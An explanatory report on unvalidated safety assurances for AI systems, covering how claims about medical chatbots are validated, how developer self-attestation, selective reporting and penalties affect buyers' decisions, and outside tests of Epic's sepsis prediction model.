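# Unvalidated safety assurances and how they enter institutional decisions about AI systems

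## What a safety assurance is and what would validate it

A safety assurance is a statement, with or without evidence, that an AI system is acceptably safe for some use. It usually comes from the company that developed or sells the system, and may appear in a sales brochure, a procurement form or a system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards). An assurance is unvalidated until someone independent has checked it. Hospitals, government agencies and developers often have to decide what to do with a system before that happens. The unchecked assurance can then take the place of a decision, and people use the system as though someone with authority had approved it.

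Engineers often use the word "assurance" differently. The glossary of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mostly treats it as the "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. A company can state that its system is safe without having such grounds, so a buyer who receives that statement needs to find out whether any grounds support it.

### An example claim

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to clinics by claiming that "our assistant gives unsafe medical advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers". Researchers have tested enough real medical chatbots to show how much a clinic would still have to ask about that claim.

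Validating a safety assurance would have to include specifying which version of the system was tested. In late 2024, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 questions to four public chatbots for *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025). The model behind Meta's public site changed partway through, so 15 of the 222 Llama answers came from Llama 3.0 and the rest from Llama 3.1. The rate of unsafe answers measured on one version is evidence about the next only if there is reason to think the two behave alike.

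Validating a safety assurance requires asking which users it covers. The questions in that study were short ones of the kind patients type into a search engine ("How do I get rid of my headache?"), and they left out most of what a doctor would want to know. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built its test from written consultations in which physicians ask specialists for advice. An assistant could do well on one test and badly on the other. Validation also has to account for persistent users. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) used 500 three-turn conversations in which someone seriously ill announces a plan to self-treat and keeps asking about medication. Across eight models, 26.4% of first answers were unsafe, but 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe answer. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so neither number estimates the rate in ordinary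 use. They do show that the rate per answer can be much lower than the rate per conversation, which is closer to what a patient would experience.

A safety assurance also depends on what counts as "unsafe". Draelos and colleagues called an answer unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient, and 5% to 13% of answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Their wider category, "problematic", also included answers that omitted a critical fact or failed to ask a critical question, and it covered 21.6% to 43.2% of the same answers. The choice of definition matters because much medical harm comes from what an adviser leaves out. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a seller who counted only the dangerous things the assistant wrote would miss most of them.

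The choice of judge can change the result just as much. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 of those conversations and tested whether models noticed the missing information or answered confidently anyway. On a sample of 50 answers, four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. GPT-5.5 failed 14% of its own answers, while three judges from other companies failed 30% of them. Part of that difference arose because GPT-5.5 graded every model leniently, and the sample is too small to determine how much it favoured itself. Still, its own grades alone moved it from third place to second among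 the four models.

The last question is how many answers the company tested. If the true rate of unsafe answers is $p$, and the $n$ test answers are roughly independent, the chance of seeing no unsafe answers is $(1-p)^n$. A test with no unsafe answers supports "the rate is below $p$" with 95% confidence once that chance drops to 5%, which takes about $3/p$ answers. To support the seller's claim of a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 answers, none of them unsafe. The largest test suite reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) had 2,100 prompts, and a perfect result on it shows, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below 1 in 701. An assistant with twice the claimed rate would give no unsafe answers to those 2,100 prompts about two times in three.

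The size of a test also affects who judges it. Fifteen physicians rated the 888 answers in the study by Draelos and colleagues. Rating 30,000 would be a very large job for doctors, so a company would probably give most of it to an AI judge. The judge that Jamil and Schmitt used agreed with physicians on 94.3% of the answers they checked. That is high for this kind of work, but it still means they disagreed on about 1 answer in 18, which is hundreds of times more frequent than the event the seller claims to have measured. Unless doctors re-examine a good share of the answers the judge passed, the figure of 1 in 10,000 could mostly reflect the judge's errors.

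### Claim, evidence, validation and decision

The seller's sentence is the claim, and the test questions, answers and grades are evidence for it. Validation means checking, with adequate evidence, that the claim holds for the system and use in question. The decision is whether the clinic uses the assistant.

Validating a safety assurance does not settle whether to use the system. A clinic could confirm that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 and still refuse, because it treats newborns and considers even that rate too high. It could also go ahead without validation, as a supervised trial. An official who openly records the known and unknown risks before proceeding has legitimately accepted a risk. The problem arises when nobody notices that validation is missing.

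ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for testing and certification, also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms a claim about results already obtained, while validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. A company would need verification to support the claim "The assistant gave no unsafe answer to our 2,100 questions," and validation to support the claim "It will give fewer than one unsafe answer in 10,000 in your clinic." A company can easily make the second claim when it has support only for the first.

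Every assurance also has a scope: the version, property, use and period it covers. The period is easy to forget. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, warns that AI systems change so often that an accurate audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks".

### First-, second- and third-party checking

Checking is first-party when the developer or seller does it, second-party when the buyer or someone else with a user's interest in the product does it, and third-party when the checker is separate from both. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party checking. Regulators who protect consumers count as second-party because they represent users.

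*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for AI audits, follows this convention and cites public agencies that buy AI products as a case where second-party audits may be needed. But *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), on auditing under EU law, uses "second-party" for contractors that the developer hires and "third-party" only for organisations that have no contract with the developer. A testing firm paid by the developer can therefore be a third party in one document and a second party in another. In the more common usage, which also fits most AI testing today, a third-party assessment is an examination by a body other than the developer and the buyer, whoever pays for it.

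Third-party checking therefore need not be independent. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and treat impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, as a separate property. For an AI claim, even both are not quite enough, because a neutral tester who sees only what the developer chooses to show may be unable to find the problem. Independent validation must come from someone who does not gain from the answer and can see enough to reach a different conclusion from the developer's. Degrees of assurance, and ways of keeping auditors honest when developers pay them, build on that definition.

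### Why publishing a document does not validate it

Transparency lets outsiders read what a developer did, whereas validation means that someone has checked whether the developer's claim holds. People confuse the two partly because a long, technical system card looks like the product of a check. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that adopters commonly rely on the results in such documents instead of running their own tests. They reviewed 186 release reports from developers and found that reporting on topics such as bias and privacy was sparse and often superficial. Even a thorough report would not validate a developer's claims, because it would still be the developer's own account.

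Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot validate a safety assurance, because many of the details that matter are confidential, some of them rightly, and the public ones often take an expert to interpret. Readers of a public report can rarely know the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

Publication makes validation easier. Afrasyab could show that GPT-5.5's score depended on the judge because the answers had been kept, so three other judges could regrade the same text. That would have been impossible if only the 14% figure had been kept.

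An unvalidated claim may still be true. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, puts the burden on those who release AI systems to prove that the systems perform as claimed. This rule settles who must produce evidence, and a seller who has not yet produced it may well be right. A buyer who treats the missing check as evidence that the product is dangerous makes the same mistake as one who treats it as evidence that the product is safe.

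### Endorsements, certificates, authorisations and warranties

Several other kinds of statement resemble assurances, and sellers do not always distinguish between them. One is an endorsement, which is a recommendation. A hospital on a seller's customer list has not necessarily given one. Similarly, ISO/IEC state that a trade name in their standard is included for convenience and is not an endorsement.

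A certificate is a third party's formal statement that a product has met stated requirements. When the product's supplier makes the statement, ISO/IEC call it a declaration, and government purchasers usually call it "self-attestation". NTIA treats independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification and describes licensing as certification that the law requires before release. A certificate is only as informative as its requirements, so a clinic cannot learn from a data security certificate whether a product gives sound medical advice.

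An authorisation is a decision by someone with the authority to allow a stated use. NIST's glossary entry for federal information systems defines an *authorization to operate* as an official management decision by a senior official who explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, to individuals and to the nation. With an assurance, the seller describes the product, but nobody on the buyer's side has yet taken responsibility for using it.

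A warranty is a legal promise that gives the buyer a remedy if the seller breaks it. ISO/IEC note that even a formal statement of conformity does not by itself provide "contractual or other legal guarantees". A clinic that wants to hold the seller to 1 in 10,000 needs the figure in the contract, with a definition of "unsafe" and an agreed way to count.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the seller is honest and the true rate is 1 in 20,000, but nobody has ever checked. The claim is then true but unvalidated. A clinic that buys because of the claim gets a good product, but only by luck, since it would have bought just as readily from a seller whose identical claim was false.

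Suppose an outside laboratory runs the seller's own test questions and gets the same score as the seller. This rules out a made-up number, and in ISO/IEC's terms it is verification. But the seller may have picked easy questions or trained the assistant on them. Wu and colleagues deliberately trained two models on the public half of their benchmark, and both scored almost perfectly on that half but not on the cases kept private. None of the models they were actually evaluating showed that pattern, so the suspicion is often unfounded, but they needed the private cases to find out. To begin validating the claim, the laboratory would need questions the seller had never seen, drawn from the kind of use the clinic has in mind.

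Secret government tests are a harder case. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems the tests uncovered. Suppose one of these bodies examined the medical assistant thoroughly, found that the claim held, and kept the results confidential. Strictly, the claim is now validated, but the clinic cannot know that. It can learn only that a test took place, which would also be true if the product had failed. The clinic therefore has to treat the claim as unvalidated, while an official who has read the results does not. A short public conclusion naming the version, the use and the finding would give the clinic a reason to accept the claim without exposing sensitive details, although the clinic would be trusting the agency's judgement rather than inspecting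 the evidence.

Assurances like this one inform five kinds of decision. Buyers decide whether to purchase a system, and those who maintain approved-product lists decide whether to add it. Officials authorise particular uses, and certifiers grant or refuse certificates. Developers decide whether to release a model, and this is the only one of the five decisions in which the institution relying on the assurance also wrote it.

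## How much a developer's own word should count

A clinic choosing an AI medical assistant usually starts with a safety assurance from the company selling it. That assurance is evidence of safety only if developers of safe systems are more likely to give it than developers of unsafe ones. Often they are only slightly more likely to, and in those cases the assurance should barely change the clinic's mind.

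### The likelihood ratio

For any piece of evidence, divide the chance of seeing it if the system is safe by the chance of seeing it if the system is unsafe. The result is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes's rule uses it to update the odds that the system is safe:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

Suppose 70% of systems like this one are safe, which gives odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33. Suppose also that developers of safe systems always give an assurance, while developers of unsafe systems give one 90% of the time, either because they don't know about the problem or because they are hiding it. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which raises the odds to 2.59. The assurance therefore raises the buyer's estimate that the system is safe by only about two percentage points, from 70%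 to 72%.

Now suppose the buyer learns that the system passed a test that 95% of safe systems pass and 20% of unsafe ones pass. A safe system is 4.75 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so the probability that the system is safe rises from 70% to about 92%. About 1 in 12 such purchases would then be unsafe, down from about 3 in 10 before the test.

The result also depends on the prior. From a prior of 30%, the same pass raises the buyer's estimate only to 67%. A buyer with no record of how similar systems turned out has to guess the prior, and should check whether a pessimistic guess would change the decision.

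Buyers can also easily count the same evidence more than once. A brochure, a system card and a procurement form may all report the same test. A buyer that treated them as three separate passes would multiply the odds by 4.75 three times and arrive at 99.6%, when the evidence supports 92%.

### Selective reporting

Suppose a developer may run the test five times and report only the best result. If the runs are independent, an unsafe system fails all five with probability $0.8^5$, so it passes at least once about 67% of the time, while a safe system almost always does. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.49, and a reported pass raises the probability that the system is safe from 70% to only about 78%.

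The developer has not lied, because the pass did happen. But a buyer who saw one pass and four failures would conclude that the system was almost certainly unsafe, since a safe system would produce that record about 3 times in 100,000. The value of a reported pass falls quickly as the number of hidden attempts grows:

| Independent attempts | Chance an unsafe system passes at least once | A reported pass raises 70% to |
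|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 92% |
| 2 | 36% | 87% |
| 3 | 49% | 83% |
| 5 | 67% | 78% |
| 10 | 89% | 72% |

With ten attempts, the test result is worth no more than the bare assurance.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Two versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so a second try adds less than the table implies. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a model's lead on a public ranking must be to be convincing when its developer has privately tried several variants. In the paper's scenarios, 27 related variants required the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the variants were. Each try adds more when the developer changes something that matters, such as the questions or the judge. Afrasyab's AI judges disagreed about the same answers, so picking a judge afterwards can have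 the same effect as making extra attempts.

Chatbot Arena is a public site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test models privately and publish only the scores they liked, and that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much a developer could gain from this, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be luck, but a developer who can choose which score to publish can report the higher one. Several of these researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site. Arena scores measure what users prefer and have little to do with safety, but choosing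 which results to publish can inflate a developer's scores on any noisy test.

Buyers can also introduce this bias themselves by picking the highest of many honest scores, because the winner tends to be both good and lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that this inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, their correction lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. That change is small, but new leaders on that benchmark in 2025 typically won by only 0.8 points. Small leads are often meaningless even without selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on another leaderboard, and 391 of the gaps were too small to count as statistical evidence that the higher-ranked model was better.

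A buyer rarely knows how many attempts a developer made. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden attempts there could be before a claim becomes too uncertain to accept. In the example above, a buyer who needs to be 85% sure can accept the reported pass if the developer made one or two independent attempts, but not if it made three. The buyer can therefore ask the developer whether it made more than two.

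Medicine has tried a direct remedy by making researchers name their main outcome before they see the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large, publicly funded heart trials. None of the 30 trials from before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 of them reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. All of the 25 later trials had registered, and only 2 reported such a benefit. Other things changed over those decades, including the supply of promising new heart drugs, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But 12 of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, and without registration their investigators could have presented that measure as the main result.

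Unpublished trials have a similar effect. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* draws on an earlier review of 74 trials in the files of the FDA, the US drug regulator. The results of 23 had never been published. Using the FDA's data in place of the published results reduced the apparent benefit of each of the 12 antidepressants by 10% to 41%.

### When the developer designs the test

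A rule that developers must publish every result would stop them from hiding failures, but they could still choose an easy test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) calculated how much such a choice helps, using the example of a prosecutor who chooses an investigation to persuade a judge. The same numbers apply to a developer who chooses a test to persuade a buyer.

Suppose 30% of systems are safe, and the buyer approves any system that is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no test, the buyer refuses them all. With a perfect test, it approves the 30% that are safe. The developer does best with a test that every safe system passes and that unsafe systems pass three times in seven:

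$$P(\text{pass}) = 0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6 \qquad P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

The buyer now approves 60% of the time, and half of the systems it approves are unsafe. Its reasoning is still correct. It knows how the test works and why the developer chose it, and a pass does raise the probability that a system is safe to 50%. If the developer made the test any easier, a pass would leave that probability below 50%, and the buyer would reject every system.

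The buyer gains nothing from this test. A buyer that refused every system would be right 70% of the time. With the test, the buyer is right about all of the 40% of systems it refuses and half of the 60% it approves, which is also 70%.

A stricter buyer does better. In this example, the developer's best chance of approval equals the prior divided by the buyer's threshold. If the buyer must be 90% confident that the system is safe, that chance falls to one in three, and only 1 in 10 approved systems is unsafe. A lenient buyer may get no test at all. If it starts out 70% confident and needs only 50%, it will approve anyway, so a developer who cares only about approval has no reason to risk a bad result.

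The result depends on several assumptions. The buyer and the developer start with the same prior, and the developer knows no more than the buyer when it picks the test. The buyer understands the test but cannot run one of its own. It considers approving an unsafe system as bad as refusing a safe one, which sets its approval threshold at 50%, and it approves when its belief is exactly at that threshold. The developer must report the result truthfully.

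AI purchases often break these assumptions in ways that hurt the buyer. A developer has usually seen internal results before it commissions a public test. Buyers seldom know how often unsafe systems pass. A buyer who believed that 20% of them passed, when three in seven did, would think a passing system was 68% likely to be safe when the actual chance was 50%. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops the assumption of truthful reporting and allows for the possibility that an interested party secretly wrote the official report. If the developer could turn a fail into a pass one time in ten, a system that passed the test above would be only 47% likely to be safe. A buyer who knew this would refuse to buy, so the developer would need either a harder test or a way to show that it could not tamper with the result.

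### Cheap talk

Many assurances come with no test. Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it takes no money or effort, the listener cannot verify it, and the speaker faces no penalty for lying. If a developer wants the sale whether or not its system is safe, its cheap talk about safety gives the buyer no information, because developers of safe and unsafe systems will both say whatever wins the sale.

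Most developers have something to lose from a sale that goes badly, so their interests partly overlap with the buyer's. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that in such cases the better-informed side reveals only a range in which the truth lies, even when it knows the exact value.

A standard example shows why. Let a system's quality $q$ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to rely on the system to degree $q$, and the developer would like it to rely a bit more, to degree $q + b$. Suppose the developer calls the system "poor" below some cut-off $x$ and "good" above it. The buyer responds with the average quality in each range, $x/2$ or $(1+x)/2$. A developer exactly at the cut-off must find the two responses equally attractive, so its preferred level must lie halfway between them:

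$$x + b = \frac{1 + 2x}{4} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b$$

If $b$ is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the developer describes everything above that as "good". The buyer cannot get a finer grading from talk alone, because developers just below each boundary would claim the higher grade. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, there is no cut-off and the developer's word is worthless. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that shared interests make full honesty possible, while directly opposed interests leave only "babbling", in which the words have no useful connection to the truth.

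A developer that says only "our system is safe" may know much more than that. Asking it for a precise number doesn't help unless the buyer can check the number or the developer would be penalized if it were wrong.

### When silence is informative

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end is verifiable disclosure, where a company can withhold information but cannot lie, so its silence should be informative. Suppose restaurants receive hygiene grades and may choose whether to post them. Those with an A will post it. Customers then know that a restaurant without a posted grade has a B at best, so restaurants with a B post theirs to avoid being taken for a C. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade, until only restaurants with the worst grade stay silent and customers can infer what it is.

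Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this reasoning on 324 people in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. In theory, everyone with a 2 or more should reveal it. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 did, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Silence earned them more, because the guessers overestimated the numbers that players kept hidden. Players approached the theoretical result only when they learned the true number after every round. A clinic that buys an AI assistant every few years and never finds out what the seller held back gets very little of that feedback.

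The argument also fails if disclosure is expensive, if the company fears that publishing will invite lawsuits, or if outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. The last condition matters a great deal for AI. Suppose every developer has run a certain test, and 95% of those with safe systems publish the result, compared with 40% of those with unsafe systems. Silence then lowers a 70% prior probability of safety to 16%. If only half of each group ran the test, silence lowers it only to about 60%. A developer can therefore protect itself by never running the test. Jin and colleagues mention research on sellers who avoid learning about their products so that nobody can later demand the results.

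If a developer is known to have a test result and could easily share it, its silence is much stronger evidence of a problem than having no result would be. Buyers can better distinguish these cases if they first ask whether the developer ran the test and then ask for the score.

### The case for self-attestation

Governments and large buyers often accept a developer's own attestation instead of an outside check. The argument for this has four premises: developers know their systems best, outside assessors are scarce, delay has drawbacks, and penalties deter false claims. If all four are true, checking every claim would use time and expertise to confirm what honest developers had already said.

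Developers know the most about their products because they have the training data, the internal tests and the complaints from earlier customers. But a declaration may pass on very little of that knowledge to a buyer. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats this gap in information as the core problem of regulating AI. The gap also makes it hard for a buyer to notice what the developer has left out. And a developer may know little about how a particular clinic will use the product, such as whether its patients are newborns. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to demand its evidence before accepting its conclusion.

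If assessors are scarce, somebody has to choose which claims they examine, but they could still check the riskiest uses or a random sample of declarations. Self-attestation also contributes to the scarcity. If buyers accept a free declaration as equal to an outside assessment, few developers will pay for an assessment and few people will train as assessors.

Delay can harm patients, especially those with no other source of advice. Whether it does in a given case depends on whether the buyer should use the system in the meantime. Suppose a safe assistant brings a clinic one unit of benefit a month and an unsafe one does four units of harm. Using it makes sense only if it is more than 80% likely to be safe. If the clinic has only a bare assurance, which puts that likelihood at 72%, it would expect to lose about 0.4 units a month by using the assistant, so waiting for a test is better. If the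 assistant then passes the test described earlier, the clinic can expect to gain about 0.6 units a month. The argument from delay is sound for a clinic that had good reason to start at 95%, because it would lose real benefits by waiting.

The last premise, that penalties deter false claims, matters most. If it holds, it can make up for weaknesses in the others. Suppose penalties cut the share of unsafe developers who give an assurance from 90% to 20%, while safe developers still always give one. The likelihood ratio rises to 5, and the assurance alone raises the buyer's confidence that the developer is safe from 70% to 92%, about as much as the test did.

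### Deterrence by penalty

Suppose a false declaration would earn a developer $2 million in profit, and the penalty for being caught is $30 million. If the developer cares only about money, lying pays whenever

$$q \times 30 < 2, \quad\text{so}\quad q < \frac{2}{30} \approx 6.7\%$$

where $q$ is the chance of being caught and made to pay. If it would also have to give back the profit, the threshold falls slightly, to 6.25%.

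A 7% chance of a penalty is harder to achieve than it sounds, because four things have to happen before a developer pays: someone must examine the system, the examination must reveal the problem, an authority must bring a case, and the authority must win. If the first two each have a 50% chance and the last two together have a 25% chance, the overall chance is 6.25%, which is too low to stop a purely selfish developer from lying. Random checks can raise the chance. An agency that examined one declaration in ten, caught 80% of the false ones it examined and always collected the penalty would reach 8%, which is just enough.

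The developer must also be able to pay the penalty. A start-up with $5 million in assets cannot lose $30 million, so it can expect to profit from lying as long as the chance of being caught is below 40%. Small developers with one product may be the hardest to deter with penalties.

In the United States, the main law of this kind for government purchases is the False Claims Act, which covers people who knowingly make false claims for federal money. According to PRIA's *Railroad Board Freezes Penalties After Losing Inflation Data*, which summarises a May 2026 government notice, the penalty ranges from $14,308 to $28,618 per claim. A developer that sent 36 monthly invoices based on one false declaration would face at most about $1 million in penalties. The government can also recover three times its losses, which is the larger threat. On a $10 million contract for a worthless system, that is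 $30 million, the figure used above. If the system had some value, the government's loss might be much smaller.

The Act helps with detection by letting private individuals, including a developer's own employees, sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Its definition of "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a developer cannot always escape liability by not testing. However, the Act concerns federal money, so a clinic spending its own would have to rely on its contract or on consumer protection law.

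Whoever brings the case must also show that the statement was false. That is possible for "Fewer than 1 unsafe answer in 10,000", given enough answers and an agreed definition of "unsafe", but not for "Built with patient safety in mind". *Vague lies and lax standards of proof* (Drugov and Troya-Martinez, 2018) models a seller who may be fined for misleading buyers and who chooses both how biased and how precise its advice will be. Penalties can therefore lead a developer to write vaguer claims as well as more honest ones. A buyer that wants to rely on penalties should draft the claim and ask the developer to sign it.

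### Cars as a working example

US vehicle regulation is probably the strongest example of self-attestation working in practice. Manufacturers certify that each vehicle meets every applicable safety standard, and NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, does not approve new cars before sale, according to its *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025). The U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* provision prohibits a company from issuing a certificate if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading.

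The agency then checks a sample. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* says the agency buys new vehicles from ordinary dealerships, as a customer would, and pays independent laboratories to test them. It publishes its test procedures but encourages manufacturers to test more stringently than these require. If a vehicle appears to fail, engineers investigate, and the case can end in a recall or legal action. NHTSA has run this programme since 1968 and calls it a strong incentive for quality control, though this is the agency's view of its own work.

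Fines alone might not deter a manufacturer from ignoring a safety standard. The federal regulation *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (eCFR) sets a maximum fine of $27,874 per violation, with each vehicle counted separately. But it caps the total for a related series of violations at about $139 million, which a manufacturer would reach after some 5,000 cars. A company that saved $1,000 on each of 100,000 cars by ignoring a standard would gain $100 million, so the maximum fine would deter it only if its chance of being caught were above 72%. Recalls add to the deterrent, because manufacturers must notify owners and provide a remedy. If repairs cost $2,000 per car, the company would stand to lose another $200 million, and the threshold would fall to about 30%.

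Most AI systems lack the supports that make this arrangement credible, the first of which is a written standard. The law requires vehicle safety standards to use objective terms, so a laboratory can show that a car's brakes failed. No comparable standard defines an unsafe medical answer, and Draelos and colleagues found that the share of bad answers depends heavily on the definition. In a letter about seat covers sold separately from cars, NHTSA explained that the seller had no duty to certify them because no standard applied. An AI developer that certifies its product as "safe" without any standard is in a similar position, but its buyers may believe the certificate is meaningful.

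Recalls are another gap, because outside fields such as vehicles and medical devices, which already have safety regulators, often no authority can order a developer to fix a faulty model or tell past users about the fault. AI should be easier to fix than a car in one respect, since a developer can change a model on its own servers overnight, but the developer cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded. Easy updates also weaken spot checks, because the version a laboratory tests in March may be replaced by April, while a car bought from a dealership stays the same.

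Harm from AI is also harder to measure than harm from vehicles. A crash leaves a damaged vehicle and usually a police report, and a pattern of crashes can expose a defect that every test missed. A patient whose AI assistant failed to mention an urgent symptom may never connect the advice with what happened later. Many severe errors result from omissions, so much of the harm would be of this kind. This weakens deterrence by lowering the chance of being caught.

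Even the car system has trouble with unfamiliar designs. NHTSA (2020) stated that its test procedures govern the agency's own testing and that manufacturers need not design vehicles that can be tested that way. A company can therefore certify a novel vehicle that the agency has no established way to test. Until the agency develops a test, buyers have little besides the manufacturer's word.

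## What outside tests have found

Hospitals, schools and a city government have relied on AI products that outsiders tested only later. In several cases, the product performed much worse than its buyers had reason to expect. We can't estimate from these cases how often safety assurances are wrong, because outsiders tend to test claims they already doubt.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hospitals that already used Epic's software could easily add the model, and hundreds did. Epic's software covers 54% of US patients, according to a company figure cited by the University of Michigan (2024).

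Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model at their own hospital. It covered more than 38,000 hospitalisations of nearly 28,000 patients in 2018 and 2019, according to Healthcare Innovation. The AUC was only 0.63. The hospital's alert threshold was within the range Epic suggested, according to a news article archived by the AI Incident Database. At that threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also identified only 7% of the sepsis patients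 whom doctors had missed, the ones a warning could help most.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the result, saying the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. If tuning means choosing a different alert threshold, it could catch more patients while causing more false alarms, but it couldn't change the AUC, which covers every threshold. Retraining could change the AUC, but the first version had fixed coefficients. A hospital might still have improved the results by changing which patients the model scored, so Epic's objection could explain some of the gap.

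Another likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could look accurate because its scores reflected that suspicion. Later University of Michigan research found that the scores didn't separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

The model's performance also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. The top of that range matches the top of Epic's, so Epic's figures may have been accurate for the hospitals where it measured them. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters in which the model did worse at hospitals with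 more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Even if Epic's figures were accurate where it measured them, they could have badly misled such a hospital about how well the model would work for its own patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Epic told researchers in a video meeting that this version's AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but nobody had published a test of it across several outside health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then reported a test on 227,091 encounters at four such systems. Staff saw alerts from the new version while the old one kept scoring the same patients in the background, so the researchers could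 compare the two directly.

| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Score threshold that caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

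Epic's claim about the AUC was broadly accurate this time, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But a hospital that knew only the AUC would not have known how many false alarms to expect. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within the next 12 hours.

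The last column of the table reflects a limit of the model. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. The threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases therefore gave a usable warning in only about 42% of all cases. A threshold that worked at one hospital could also fail at another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of the cases in the test, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

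All four health systems had retrained the model, so the study doesn't show how well it works without retraining. The alerts may also have made the model look better than it was. The study identified suspected infections partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert might have prompted a doctor to place those orders. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

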